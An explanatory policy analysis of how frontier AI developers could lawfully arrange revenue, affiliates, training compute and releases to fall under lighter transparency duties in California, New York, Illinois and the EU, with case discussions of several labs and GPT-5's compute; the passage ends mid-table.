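# Regulatory Arbitrage Under Inconsistent Frontier AI Transparency Rules

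## The rules and what counts as regulatory arbitrage

Regulatory arbitrage is the practice of lawfully arranging an activity so that a less demanding rule applies to it. The term comes from finance and tax law, where companies have long shifted profits, headquarters and transactions to come under whichever rules cost them least. The developers of the most powerful AI models now have a similar opportunity. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring them to publish safety information and report dangerous incidents, and the European Union's AI Act contains comparable duties. The four regimes have much in common but differ on which companies and models they cover, how far they apply outside their borders and which documents developers must produce.

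The main thing a developer can gain from those differences is the freedom to withhold information. The state laws require disclosure, but they do not require an official to approve a model's safety before its release. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes California's law as a way of generating evidence about AI risks for later policy. Companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it. Public bodies then check the companies' claims, but they have little to check if the evidence is not disclosed.

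### The four regimes

California acted first with Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. New York and Illinois later copied most of its definitions.

The statutory text in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines a foundation model as an AI model that is trained on a broad data set, produces general-purpose output and is adaptable to many distinct tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model whose training compute, the total number of operations used to train it, exceeds 10^26. An operation (often abbreviated FLOP) is a single arithmetic step on a number. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model.

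A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained a frontier model, or has started training a model and intends to use enough computing power for it to qualify as one. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share a controlling owner with it.

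New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses the same two numbers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025. On 27 March 2026 she signed amendments that aligned it with the Californian law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The amended Act applies from 1 January 2027. Unlike California's law, it covers only frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in New York State, and it exempts accredited New York colleges and universities to the extent that they are doing academic research on AI models (New York State Legislature, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with the state that names their principal owners.

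Illinois followed with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026 according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), or 7 July according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, large developers must file a disclosure statement from that date, but the duties to publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year begin on 1 January 2028. No other state yet requires an annual independent audit.

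The provisions on transparency reports and incident reports specify no later start date, so they appear to apply from the start of 2027. During 2027, a large developer's transparency report in Illinois must therefore summarise risk assessments carried out under a framework that Illinois does not yet require. This mismatch should matter little in practice, because California already requires the framework from any developer its law covers.

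The European Union's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to produce some basic documentation, with exceptions for certain open-source releases. It places heavier duties on providers of systemic-risk models, the Act's top tier. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this tier once its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. A provider may contest the presumption, and the European Commission may designate a model below the threshold as systemic-risk. Classification does not depend on company revenue.

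A provider can meet these duties by following the Code of Practice, a voluntary document with a chapter on safety and security. Under that chapter, the provider writes a risk framework and a report on each systemic-risk model. It sends these to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models, but the public may see only a summary. The Commission has had the power to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026.

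*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that developers' responsibilities are largely the same under American and international instruments: write a safety framework, publish it at least in redacted form, assess the model's dangerous capabilities and reduce the risks. But the EU regime covers more models than any American state law, and it also covers risks that the state laws leave out, such as large-scale manipulation and violations of rights.

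A law's coverage tests are the conditions that decide whether it applies. Lawyers call the territorial test a nexus, meaning the link between a developer's activity and a place that allows that place's law to apply.

| Regime | Compute test | Revenue test | Territorial reach | Main documents owed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Over $500 million triggers the fuller duties | No territorial clause | All: short transparency report. Large: safety framework, risk summaries |
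| New York, RAISE Act | Same | Same | Models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state | As California; large developers add a disclosure statement |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Same | Same | No general clause; only the disclosure statement depends on activity in the state | As New York; large developers add a yearly audit report from 2028 |
| EU, AI Act and Code | Presumption above 10^25 operations; designation possible below | None | Models placed on the EU market, wherever the provider is based | Technical documentation; for systemic-risk models, a framework and model report to the AI Office |

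Developers have little room for arbitrage between the states. The three state laws use the same compute and revenue thresholds, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that they amount to a de facto national standard because developers will deploy their models in all three states anyway. The differences between the EU and state rules are much larger. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations falls into the EU's top tier but under none of the state laws. A company with $100 million in revenue and a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would face the full set of EU duties but only the lighter duties under the state laws.

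Federal law has not replaced any of this. As of early December 2026, Congress has enacted no frontier AI statute, and the June 2026 executive order set up only a voluntary scheme for giving the government early access to models. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July, would require the largest developers nationwide to publish frameworks, undergo independent audits and report incidents, and its sponsors narrowed the provisions that would override state law, according to Capitol Releases. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models.

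### Which state duties bind every frontier developer

In all three states, a frontier developer of any size, including one below the $500 million threshold, must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must include the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages it supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use. The developer must also report critical safety incidents to the state and may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

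These statutes define catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or the model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

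California and Illinois also protect employees of frontier developers who report such dangers. New York has no equivalent protection, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes in *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*.

Some requirements apply only to large frontier developers. They must publish a frontier AI framework, which explains how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk. In each transparency report, they must summarize their risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. They must also send the state a regular summary, by default every three months, of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally. They are also subject to the New York and Illinois disclosure statement requirements and the Illinois audit.

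Some widely read summaries blur this division. The digest in the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), a legislative analysis of SB 53, assigns safety frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports all to "large" developers. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) says that the law "primarily" binds large developers and lists transparency reports and incident reporting among their duties. The Future of Privacy Forum's account of the RAISE Act makes the opposite mistake. It says that all frontier developers must summarise their catastrophic risk assessments, which the statute requires only of large ones. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* gets the division right.

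The loose version has some merit. None of the seven items in the basic report concerns danger, and the main civil penalty provisions in the New York and Illinois statutes mention only large developers. The public will therefore learn very little about risk from a company under the revenue line, even though the law covers it. That coverage still matters for regulatory arbitrage, because a developer that stays below $500 million in revenue avoids only some of its duties. To avoid them all, it would have to fall outside the compute test or, in New York, the territorial test.

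### Arbitrage, evasion and ordinary business

In the best-known account of regulatory arbitrage, the tax scholar Victor Fleischer defines it as exploiting "a gap between the economics of a deal and its regulatory treatment" (abstract in TaxProf Blog's *Fleischer*, 2010). The parties restructure the deal so that it attracts less regulation while its economics stay roughly the same. *The Law of Two Prices* (Partnoy, 2019) describes nearly the same gap, between a transaction's economic substance and its legal treatment, and contrasts it with price differences in finance. When traders exploit a price difference between two markets, their buying and selling tends to close it, whereas a difference in regulatory cost lasts as long as the rules differ, however many companies take advantage of it.

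In frontier AI, regulatory arbitrage means lawfully arranging a company, model or release so that it falls under a less demanding rule, while the underlying activity stays much the same. For example, a company might keep its revenue in an entity that does not count as an affiliate, hold a training run below a threshold, or release a model in one territory but not another.

Suppose a developer is planning a training run close to the American threshold. If it stops at 9 × 10^25 operations because the money ran out, or because further training brought little improvement, it has made an ordinary business choice, and the lighter regulation is a side effect. If it had planned a run of 1.2 × 10^26 and cut it back mainly to stay outside the state laws, while selling much the same product to the same customers, that is regulatory arbitrage. If it completes the larger run, understates the total and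 publishes nothing, that is evasion, which breaks the law. If it completes the larger run, counts honestly and publishes the bare minimum, it has complied, even if readers learn little from what it publishes.

A company that trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and publishes no transparency report may have stopped there because it ran out of money or because it wanted to avoid regulation. The two cases look identical from outside, and usually only the developer knows the reason.

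The definition is also unclear about how much an activity can change and still count as the same. Cutting a training run by a quarter changes the model at least slightly, and if the model becomes much less capable, the activity is no longer the same. Legislators who choose a compute threshold have also accepted that models below it will go unregulated. The case for calling a cut arbitrage is strongest when the developer gives up almost nothing in capability, sales or customers.

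Legal scholars call conduct "avoision" when it is unclear whether it is avoidance, which is lawful, or evasion, which is not. Leo Katz used the term this way in 1996. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) applies the idea to the EU AI Act. Under the paper's definition, behaviour counts as avoision only if it complies with the letter of the law, runs against the law's intent, and makes economic sense, for instance by saving compliance costs.

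Yew and colleagues sort the possible manoeuvres by what a company is trying to escape. It may try to leave the AI Act's scope altogether, qualify for an exemption, or fall into a category with lighter duties. Most of their precedents come from outside AI, because they found "little documentation of avoision in the wild" under the Act, which was still new when they wrote. When the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, seed producers turned to radiation and mutagenic chemicals, which gave them plants with similar qualities that did not legally count as genetically modified. Japan killed about 330 whales a year under an exemption for scientific research. Chrysler designed a small car so that it would count as a light truck under American environmental rules.

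The condition about intent matters a lot in the American cases. In the opening findings of SB 53, California's legislators wrote that they wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier" and accepted that such companies might need additional legislation later. A small company that publishes no safety framework is therefore doing what the legislators expected. That is harder to say of a frontier company that arranges its accounts to look small.

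Yew and colleagues cite estimates that compliance with the AI Act could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems and models. A company with revenue above $500 million would hardly rearrange a product launch to save that. Its stronger motives probably concern what the required documents disclose and commit it to. A risk report may contain embarrassing test results or details useful to a competitor, and all three state laws oblige a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes.

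### Five questions for any alleged case

Accusations of regulatory arbitrage tend to run several claims together. It helps to ask about them separately:

1. Is there a gap? Two regimes must treat the same developer, model or release differently.
2. Could a developer use it? The move has to be lawful, feasible and worth its cost.
3. Did a developer behave that way?
4. Was the difference in rules the cause?
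5. Did the public or a regulator learn less as a result?

Reading the laws is usually enough to establish whether there is a gap, but the statutes are new, and a court may later interpret a clause differently from the lawyers who now advise on it.

Whether a developer could use the gap depends on more than the wording of the rules. In *Technology Firms and the Limits on Regulatory Arbitrage* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019), the legal scholar Elizabeth Pollman asks why companies do not engage in more arbitrage, given how much they stand to gain. She answers partly with a list of constraints from Fleischer. The law may let a judge disregard an artificial arrangement, and restructuring costs money. Lawyers may decline to approve a scheme that could damage their reputations, and managers may think it wrong. A company that dodges a rule too openly may also provoke a stricter one, which is a particular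 concern for an AI developer that lobbies against new regulation.

An outsider trying to establish what a developer did needs facts that the developer often controls. For example, no public system measures training compute. SB 53 indirectly reflects this problem. From 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the law's main definitions every year and consider, among other things, whether anyone other than the developer can verify who is covered.

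Most allegations of arbitrage will be weakest on causation. A late European release, or a training run that ends just below a threshold, could be arbitrage, but it could equally be the result of a chip shortage, a translation problem or a cautious product team. Better evidence would be an internal document, a change of plan soon after a rule changed, or a developer's different treatment of two markets that are similar except for their rules. A company's own explanation is some evidence, but weaker than it might seem, because the company has an incentive to blame a law it is campaigning against and to give some other reason if it is quietly avoiding the law.

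Even a proven case of arbitrage may not deprive the public of information, because the developer might still publish it voluntarily or to comply with another regime. For example, people in Brussels or Chicago can read a framework that a company puts on its website to satisfy California. But the summaries of internal risk assessments that large developers send confidentially to California's Office of Emergency Services are exempt from the state's public records law, so a regulator elsewhere cannot get them through a public records request. If a developer escapes the duty to file with its own regulator, that regulator may have no substitute.

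## Developers below the $500 million revenue test

A laboratory can train one of the world's most powerful models with almost no revenue, because investors fund the computers long before the laboratory has paying customers. California, New York and Illinois classify such a laboratory as a frontier developer but not a large one, so it does not have to publish any assessment of whether its model is dangerous.

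The gap is plain from the statutes. Finding a company that has used it on purpose is much harder.

### How the test works

The revenue test counts the whole business's revenue for the previous calendar year, including revenue unrelated to AI. The newsletter post *More on SB 53*, written while the bill was still before California's legislature, cites a count of about 9,100 American companies with sales above $500 million in 2024, including banks, hospital systems and retailers. Almost none of them trains a frontier model, so the compute test excludes them. Money from investors does not count toward the revenue test because ordinary accounting treats the proceeds of a share sale as capital, so a laboratory could raise $10 billion and still report no revenue.

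The test also counts the revenue of affiliates. Affiliation depends on control, which neither the California nor the New York text defines. The wording closely follows a federal securities rule that defines control as the power to direct a company's management and policies, through votes, a contract or other means. If a court adopted that definition, an investor that effectively ran the company could count as an affiliate even with less than half the shares, but an ordinary minority investor would not.

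Suppose a laboratory had $300 million in revenue in 2026, and its founder also controls a sister company that had $250 million. Neither exceeds $500 million alone, but their combined revenue is $550 million, so the laboratory is a large frontier developer in 2027. Now suppose that, instead of a sister company, the laboratory has a 15% shareholder with $50 billion in revenue and no power to direct it. None of the shareholder's revenue counts, so the laboratory's total for the test remains $300 million.

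A developer's duties also depend on when its revenue passes $500 million. A laboratory that earned $300 million in 2025 and $600 million in 2026 stays under California's lighter duties until the end of 2026, even after it passes the threshold. On 1 January 2027 it becomes a large developer in all three states at once, because the New York and Illinois laws take effect that day. California and New York give it no grace period to write a safety framework. Illinois allows extra time for the audit, which must begin by 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

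This delay could matter more in AI than in most industries. A laboratory that launches its first product in January could have hundreds of millions of users by December and still be required to file only the basic report.

The statutes refer to the revenue the companies "collectively" had, which could mean either a simple sum or a consolidated total that leaves out sales within the group. In the example above, suppose $60 million of the sister company's revenue came from renting computers to the laboratory. The simple sum would still be $550 million, but the consolidated total would be $490 million, putting the laboratory below the $500 million threshold.

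It is also unclear when a company must be an affiliate for its revenue to count. The test uses the previous year's revenue but does not specify whether to include that year's affiliates or current ones. If the founder sells the sister company in January 2027, its 2026 revenue might still count, so the laboratory would stay large for the rest of the year, or it might be excluded immediately, leaving the laboratory with $300 million.

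New York's regulator could settle both points, because the amending bill (New York State Senate, 2026) lets it adopt rules to implement the Act. California's legislators removed a similar power from their bill. An earlier draft would have let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covered (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, 2025). Under the final law, the Department of Technology can only recommend that the legislature make changes.

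### What a smaller developer owes and escapes

| Subject | At or below $500 million | Above $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency report | Seven basic facts about the model and developer | Also summaries of risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
| Safety framework | None | Publish it, follow it and review it every year; explain material changes within 30 days |
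| Risks from internal use | None | Regular confidential summaries to the state |
| Critical safety incidents | Report them | Report them |
| Public statements | Nothing materially false or misleading about catastrophic risk | Same, and nothing materially false about following the framework |
| Staff who report dangers, in California | No retaliation; notice of their rights | Also an anonymous internal channel, with monthly updates to the person reporting |
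| Extra duties in New York | None | Disclosure of main owners; a share of the regulator's costs |
| Extra duties in Illinois | None | The same kind of disclosure; a yearly independent audit from 2028 |
| Main civil penalties | None specified | Up to $1 million per violation in California; up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois |

As the last row shows, the gap is wider than the list of duties suggests. The penalty clause in AGORA's text of SB 53 names only large frontier developers, as do the clauses in New York and Illinois. A smaller developer that fails to publish its transparency report breaks the law but faces no civil penalty under that clause. California's Attorney General might still have a case under the state's general unfair competition law, since SB 53 leaves existing remedies intact. Employees who suffer retaliation can also sue.

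### Three developers

**Safe Superintelligence** is the clearest example of a rich laboratory with little or no revenue. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded it in 2024. Dina's *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the company had no product, but had just taken a substantial investment from the chipmaker Nvidia and expected to increase its computing power tenfold within 12 months. By late August it had raised $7 billion and might have been close to unveiling its first product, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026).

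A company with no product in July 2026 is very unlikely to have had $500 million in revenue in 2025, so it is not a large frontier developer this year. To become one in 2027, it would have to earn more than $500 million in the last few months of 2026. Nvidia's revenue would put the company over the threshold immediately, but only if Nvidia controlled it, and the reports contain no indication that it does.

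It is not publicly known whether Safe Superintelligence passes the compute test. If it has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or has begun to, it must report critical safety incidents and protect staff who raise concerns. It must publish a transparency report only when it deploys a model. Until then, the public may learn nothing about the company from these laws, even though it has billions of dollars to spend.

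This looks like a regulatory gap but not arbitrage. The company chose to postpone commercial products when it was founded in June 2024. SB 53 was not introduced until January 2025, and the main Californian bill before it, SB 1047, had no revenue test, so avoiding such a test can hardly explain the choice.

**Moonshot**, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, releases the weights of many of its models for download. Its 2025 revenue was probably below $500 million, based on press estimates rather than audited accounts. Its status also depends on whether Alibaba "controls" it. Alibaba, which earns well over $100 billion a year, reported in 2024 that it held about 36% of Moonshot, though later funding rounds have probably reduced that share. Alibaba's revenue would count only if it had the power to direct Moonshot, in which case Moonshot would qualify as large regardless of its own revenue.

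The revenue test may not matter for Moonshot, however, because it is not known to meet the compute test. The figures it published for Kimi K2, its main model of July 2025, imply roughly 3 × 10^24 operations, about 3% of the American threshold of 10^26. Moonshot has since released stronger models, and the K2 figures are not enough to determine whether any of them exceeds the threshold. If one does, releasing its weights counts as deployment, and Moonshot would have to provide at least the basic report wherever the state laws apply to it.

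**xAI**, Elon Musk's AI company, has become part of a larger group, the opposite of what a company trying to look small would do. It bought X (formerly Twitter) in March 2025, and SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, bought xAI in February 2026. X and SpaceX each earn billions of dollars a year, so the group is far above $500 million. xAI very probably meets the compute test as well. Epoch AI, an outside research group, has estimated that Grok 3 and Grok 4, both released in 2025, each took several times 10^26 operations, but xAI did not supply those figures.

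The mergers probably changed xAI's legal position less than they seem to have. Musk already controlled all three companies, so the affiliate rule would arguably have added their revenue together anyway. Before the mergers, xAI's lawyers could have disputed whether his control of each company was strong enough to make it an affiliate. That would be very hard to dispute now that X and xAI belong to the same corporate group. To fall below the $500 million line again, xAI would have to separate from the other two companies and from Musk's control.

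### Does the threshold invite avoidance?

California first set the revenue threshold at $100 million. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators raised it to $500 million to address opponents' concerns, and in the same round of changes dropped independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The laboratory earning $300 million in the example above would have counted as large under the original threshold even without its sister company.

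Three business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, objected to any test based on a developer's size. They argued that small companies can build dangerous models too, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek. The expert group that Governor Gavin Newsom appointed after vetoing SB 1047 advised against general company-level thresholds for the same reason. The experts added that such thresholds might catch huge companies in other industries that were only experimenting with AI.

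SB 53 largely answers the second worry, because a company must pass the compute test before its revenue matters. The first worry stands, but DeepSeek is a poor example of it. Its published figures imply that training V3, the base model for R1, took about 3 × 10^24 operations, so the compute test would have excluded DeepSeek whatever its revenue. Safe Superintelligence would be a better example if it turned out to have trained a frontier model.

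*More on SB 53* raises a broader objection, common among economists, that a threshold puts different costs on companies doing the same thing. It can discourage companies from growing past the line and reward large buyers for handing regulated work to smaller, exempt suppliers. The post also argues that the exemption contradicts the law's purpose, since a model trained with 10^26 operations is no safer when a small company trains it. That seems right about risk, but legislators also wanted to spare small companies the cost of compliance, and the post accepts that there is a practical case for doing so.

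Outsourcing is probably the most serious of these possibilities. A technology giant could pay an independent laboratory to train a frontier model and then license the result. If the giant did not control the laboratory, the laboratory could stay below $500 million in revenue and publish only the basic facts. New York's law partly addresses this by defining a "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert", so a regulator could argue that the two companies were one developer. SB 53 has no such definition.

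Refusing revenue is much less attractive. Suppose a laboratory on course to earn $520 million turns away $30 million of business. If investors value it at twenty times its revenue, its owners give up about $600 million in paper wealth for one year without a safety framework. If the company expects to grow, it would have to refuse even more revenue the next year to stay exempt. The exemption may also shrink or disappear, and *More on SB 53* advises companies that rely on it to plan for that.

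Splitting a company is not much easier. The affiliate rule combines the pieces' revenue as long as one owner controls them, so the founder would have to give up control of a valuable business to gain anything. Moving a large payment from December to January would be far easier. It could delay large-developer status by a year for a company within a few million dollars of the threshold, and outsiders would probably never notice.

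No company is publicly known to have restructured, split itself up or held down its revenue to avoid the $500 million test. That is weak evidence that none has, because private companies rarely publish detailed accounts and the first of the three laws has been in force for less than a year. But few companies are candidates, because a candidate would need both a model trained with more than 10^26 operations and revenue near $500 million. The best-known American developers of such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, earn far more than that.

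### Measuring spending instead

New York's original RAISE Act applied to companies that had spent more than $5 million on computing for a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). The amended Act replaced this spending test with California's $500 million revenue test. The change could determine whether a laboratory with billions from investors but no customers must have a safety framework.

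Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, make the fullest case for a spending test. They want the law to regulate companies at the frontier rather than individual models, because a company's security, staff and internal practices can create dangers that don't show up in any one model's training figures. Their sample wording would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development for advanced general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure as an illustration and suggest that legislators could count only spending on computing or combine a spending test with a compute threshold.

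Counting planned spending would remove much of the revenue test's delay, since the law would cover a laboratory in the year it expanded. It would also better fit a company like Safe Superintelligence, which has raised $7 billion and is increasing its computing power tenfold. The company could plausibly spend $1 billion in a year, though its budget is not public.

The obvious way to avoid a spending test is to divide the budget among several companies so that each stays below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise this objection and reply that American law already has ways to deal with it. Courts can sometimes hold a company's owners responsible despite its separate legal identity, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. Labour law can treat closely connected businesses as a single employer, and banking law has its own tests of common control. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that an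 artificial split would be easy to spot because so few companies work at the frontier.

The reply is persuasive about crude schemes but less persuasive about the sample wording, which refers to "an individual or entity" and does not include affiliates. A legislature that adopted this wording would do better to copy the affiliate rule from the existing state laws than to leave judges to supply one.

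A spending test would also be easier to avoid than the revenue test, because a developer near the threshold would usually give up less by limiting its spending than by limiting its revenue. It might also classify some research costs as other expenses. The same computers can train a new model at night and serve customers during the day, and accountants have some discretion over how much of the bill counts as research.

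Neither test would help much if dangerous models became cheap to build. A company could then fall below any sensible revenue or spending threshold and still build a model capable of great harm. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the largest developers would still need legal oversight even then, but admit they have no very good answer for everyone else.

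## GPT-5 and the compute thresholds

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. It was the company's best model so far, but it probably took less computing power to train than GPT-4.5, released that February. Epoch AI's median estimate of GPT-5's training compute was about 5 × 10^25 operations. That is five times the EU's threshold for systemic-risk models but half the threshold that California, New York and Illinois went on to adopt. GPT-4.5 probably exceeded both thresholds.

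The timing and the commercial pressures on OpenAI suggest that regulation had little to do with what it did, although a company that wanted to escape the American thresholds might have done much the same.

### How outsiders estimate training compute

OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model, so outsiders have to estimate it, usually by adding the compute used in two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from an enormous data set. In post-training, the developer refines the model. For GPT-5, this included a large amount of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and software rewards the attempts that succeed.

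A common rule of thumb for estimating the number of operations in pretraining is to multiply six by the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) active at each step and by the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. A model with 100 billion active parameters trained on 60 trillion tokens would therefore need 3.6 × 10^25 operations for pretraining. If reinforcement learning added 1.4 × 10^25, the total would be 5 × 10^25, the same as the median estimate for GPT-5.

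Those inputs are invented, and the real ones are secret. LifeArchitect.ai's tracking page *GPT-5* puts the model's total parameters at between 300 billion and 3 trillion. If GPT-5 has twice as many active parameters as the example above assumes, both stages would need about twice as much compute, for a total of 10^26, which is the American threshold.

The evidence about hardware is better for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used between 40,000 and 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. If each chip performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly 40% of its top speed, the total would be between about 1.2 × 10^26 and 5.7 × 10^26 operations, which is above the American threshold even at the low end.

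An older list from Epoch AI, compiled in mid-2025, gives GPT-4.5 only 6.4 × 10^25. Epoch AI estimated that figure from the model's benchmark scores, because models trained with more compute tend to score higher. When it tested the method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size could put GPT-4.5 over the threshold, so the hardware evidence seems more reliable.

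We can therefore be fairly confident that GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5 and exceeded the EU threshold, but less confident that it fell below 10^26.

### Why OpenAI used less

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop mainly to extra compute becoming more useful in post-training than in pretraining. Until about September 2024, developers typically spent a hundred times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. New methods for training "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering, then made post-training far more productive. By Epoch AI's rough estimate, a developer could now get the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining, for example by spending $20 million on it instead of $200 million while keeping post-training at $2 million.

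According to Epoch AI, OpenAI didn't apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 because doing so would have taken too long. Post-training a larger model requires more experiments, more computing power for each experiment, and good training data, which takes time to collect. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and people had been expecting a model called GPT-5 since late 2023.

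OpenAI was also short of chips. Each earlier generation of GPT had used roughly a hundred times the compute of the one before, and continuing that trend would have put GPT-5 at about 10^27 operations. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI's Josh You estimates that a run of that size would have taken up around half of OpenAI's chips for three months, which the company also needed for experiments and serving customers.

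OpenAI was not cutting back on compute overall. Epoch AI counts only the final training run in its estimates, but it thinks GPT-5 probably used more compute than GPT-4.5 when experiments are included. OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

This account is a reconstruction by outsiders, and OpenAI could have had another, undisclosed motive. But the dates make it unlikely that OpenAI was trying to avoid the American threshold. OpenAI probably trained GPT-4.5 between May and September 2024, when President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and California did not enact SB 53 until September 2025. So OpenAI exceeded the threshold while a federal reporting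 rule applied, then went back below it with GPT-5 when no American rule applied.

OpenAI could have foreseen a state law, since the vetoed SB 1047 had used the same compute threshold in 2024. But training a smaller GPT-5 would at most have let OpenAI avoid the transparency report on that model. OpenAI would very probably have counted as a frontier developer anyway because it had trained GPT-4.5, and its revenue made it a large one. California would therefore still have required a safety framework from it.

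The European dates are even harder to reconcile with arbitrage. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were already on the market then into compliance. OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the cut-off, whereas a company seeking the lightest treatment would have tried hard to launch a week earlier.

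On the day it released GPT-5, OpenAI published a system card, a document describing a model's tests and safeguards. OpenAI treated GPT-5's reasoning version as highly capable in biology and chemistry under its own safety policy, so it applied extra safeguards. METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, published a separate evaluation. Together, the two documents contained much more information about risk than California now requires from a smaller frontier developer, and much of what it requires from a large one.

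### How the laws count

The state laws add the compute used for later modifications to that of the original training run, so a developer cannot keep a model below the threshold indefinitely by improving it in small steps.

Suppose OpenAI took GPT-5, at 5 × 10^25 operations, and produced two successive upgrades with 3 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning each. The first upgrade would bring the total to 8 × 10^25, still below the state laws' threshold. The second would bring it to 1.1 × 10^26, and OpenAI would have to publish a transparency report when it deployed that version. This could easily happen. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the compute used for reasoning post-training was growing tenfold every four months, though it did not expect such growth to last much more than a year.

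The state rule is harder to apply when one company modifies another's model. It covers modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", but does not specify whose model that must be. If the rule is read literally, a start-up that used 10^24 operations to adapt a downloaded model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 might become a frontier developer. Legislators wanted to spare small companies and almost certainly did not intend this, but a court or regulator will have to settle the question.

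The EU also counts cumulative compute, and the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines cover modifications in more detail. According to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the draft and final guidelines by the law firm Orrick, anything the original provider does to a model after its main training run starts counts as part of the same model, even after release. Another company that modifies the model is also treated as a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, but its duties then cover only the modification.

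The one-third rule exempts most companies that adapt a model for their own customers from provider duties, but it also allows large modifications to large models. For a model trained with as much compute as GPT-5, a third is about 1.7 × 10^25 operations. A company could add 1.6 × 10^25, more than it takes to put a new model in the EU's top tier, and still be exempt. The Commission calls the fraction "an indicative criterion", so it could presumably still treat such a company as a provider. The original provider also keeps its own duties.

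According to Orrick, the guidelines also require providers to estimate their compute to within 30%, so a developer near a threshold could honestly report 8.5 × 10^24 operations for a model that took 1.1 × 10^25. Orrick adds that providers need not count the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, which is training material produced by another AI model. This implies that a provider may have to count the compute behind synthetic data it generates privately. The state laws do not mention synthetic data.

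A provider that contests its model's classification as systemic-risk has to prove its case. If the Commission rejects its arguments, the model counts as systemic-risk from the moment it met the conditions, so the provider gains no exempt period by contesting. Providers may also have to notify the Commission before training is finished.

### Methods that save training compute

GPT-5 shows that a developer can build a better model with less training compute for ordinary commercial reasons. A developer could also use the same methods to stay below a threshold deliberately. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines four kinds of these methods and proposes a correction for each. The paper covers the AI Act and Executive Order 14110 and predates the state laws.

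| Method | Proposed correction | Treatment under current law |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning an existing model | Count it once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute | States count all of it; the EU does too for the original provider, and uses the one-third rule for others |
| Reusing an existing model to train a new one, including distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another | Assume a saving of up to tenfold | Unclear in the state laws; the EU guidelines cover some synthetic data |
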